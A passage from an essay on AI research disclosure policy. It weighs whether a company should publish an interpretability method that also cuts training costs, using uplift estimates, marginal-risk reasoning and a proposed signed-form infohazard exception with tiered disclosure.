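Estimating uplift would measure the size of each effect, which the categories don't do. The company could have one team train a model with the method and another without it, and compare the costs. It could also ask safety researchers to explain a set of failures both ways. Suppose they explain 25% without the method and 40% with it. The company would then know the size of both effects, but the uplift studies wouldn't settle whether explaining another 15% of failures is worth bringing stronger models 2.7 months closer. The company would still have to decide that.

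The answer also depends on what information others already have, as with marginal risk. Nonlinear summarises advice to consider first how large an effect the information could have, and then how rare it is. If the effect is large but others have the information or soon will, the advice is to control how people use it. If ten groups already have the interpretability method, secrecy would cause only a short delay, and limits on large training runs might do more good.

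A self-serving policy can still be right, so asking who gains from it is most useful for deciding how much evidence to demand. If a company profits from secrecy, outsiders should expect a better argument for it than the company's assurance.

Asking whether a decision can be undone favours caution, but delay can also do permanent harm. If a hospital's model makes a fatal mistake that the method would have helped prevent, publishing later does not help the patient. The test works best for a short delay with a clear purpose, such as checking whether the saving holds in larger models.

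*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, the July 2026 proposal for a "documented infohazard exception", would make the reviewers explain their decision. To restrict a finding, they would have to complete and sign a form with five parts:

1. who could misuse the finding, how, and on what scale;
2. how plausible and serious the harm is;
3. whether redaction or controlled access could reduce it;
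4. how much the researchers will release;
5. a date or condition for reconsidering.

If any part were missing, that would be a reason to refuse the restriction. A public log would record the kinds of material the researchers had withheld and who had signed. Anyone could challenge the decision, and at least half the members of the committee hearing the challenge would have to be new.

The first part of the form would be hard to apply to the interpretability method. A careful laboratory that trains a stronger model is not misusing anything, so a strict committee would refuse the restriction and the company would publish. A committee that read "misuse" more broadly could approve the restriction. The outcome would depend on how "misuse" was interpreted, although the public could at least see who had chosen the interpretation. Rivals would also learn from the log that the company had a training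 method worth hiding.

The proposal allows four levels of disclosure: full publication, publication with redactions, access for approved outsiders, and delayed release. The company could publish its explanations of particular failures, let approved safety researchers use the method, and reconsider in six months. This would address concerns about permanence and give safety researchers much of the benefit. Concerns about who gains would remain, because the company would keep its cost advantage for those six months. The company could address them by not using the cheaper training itself until the review.
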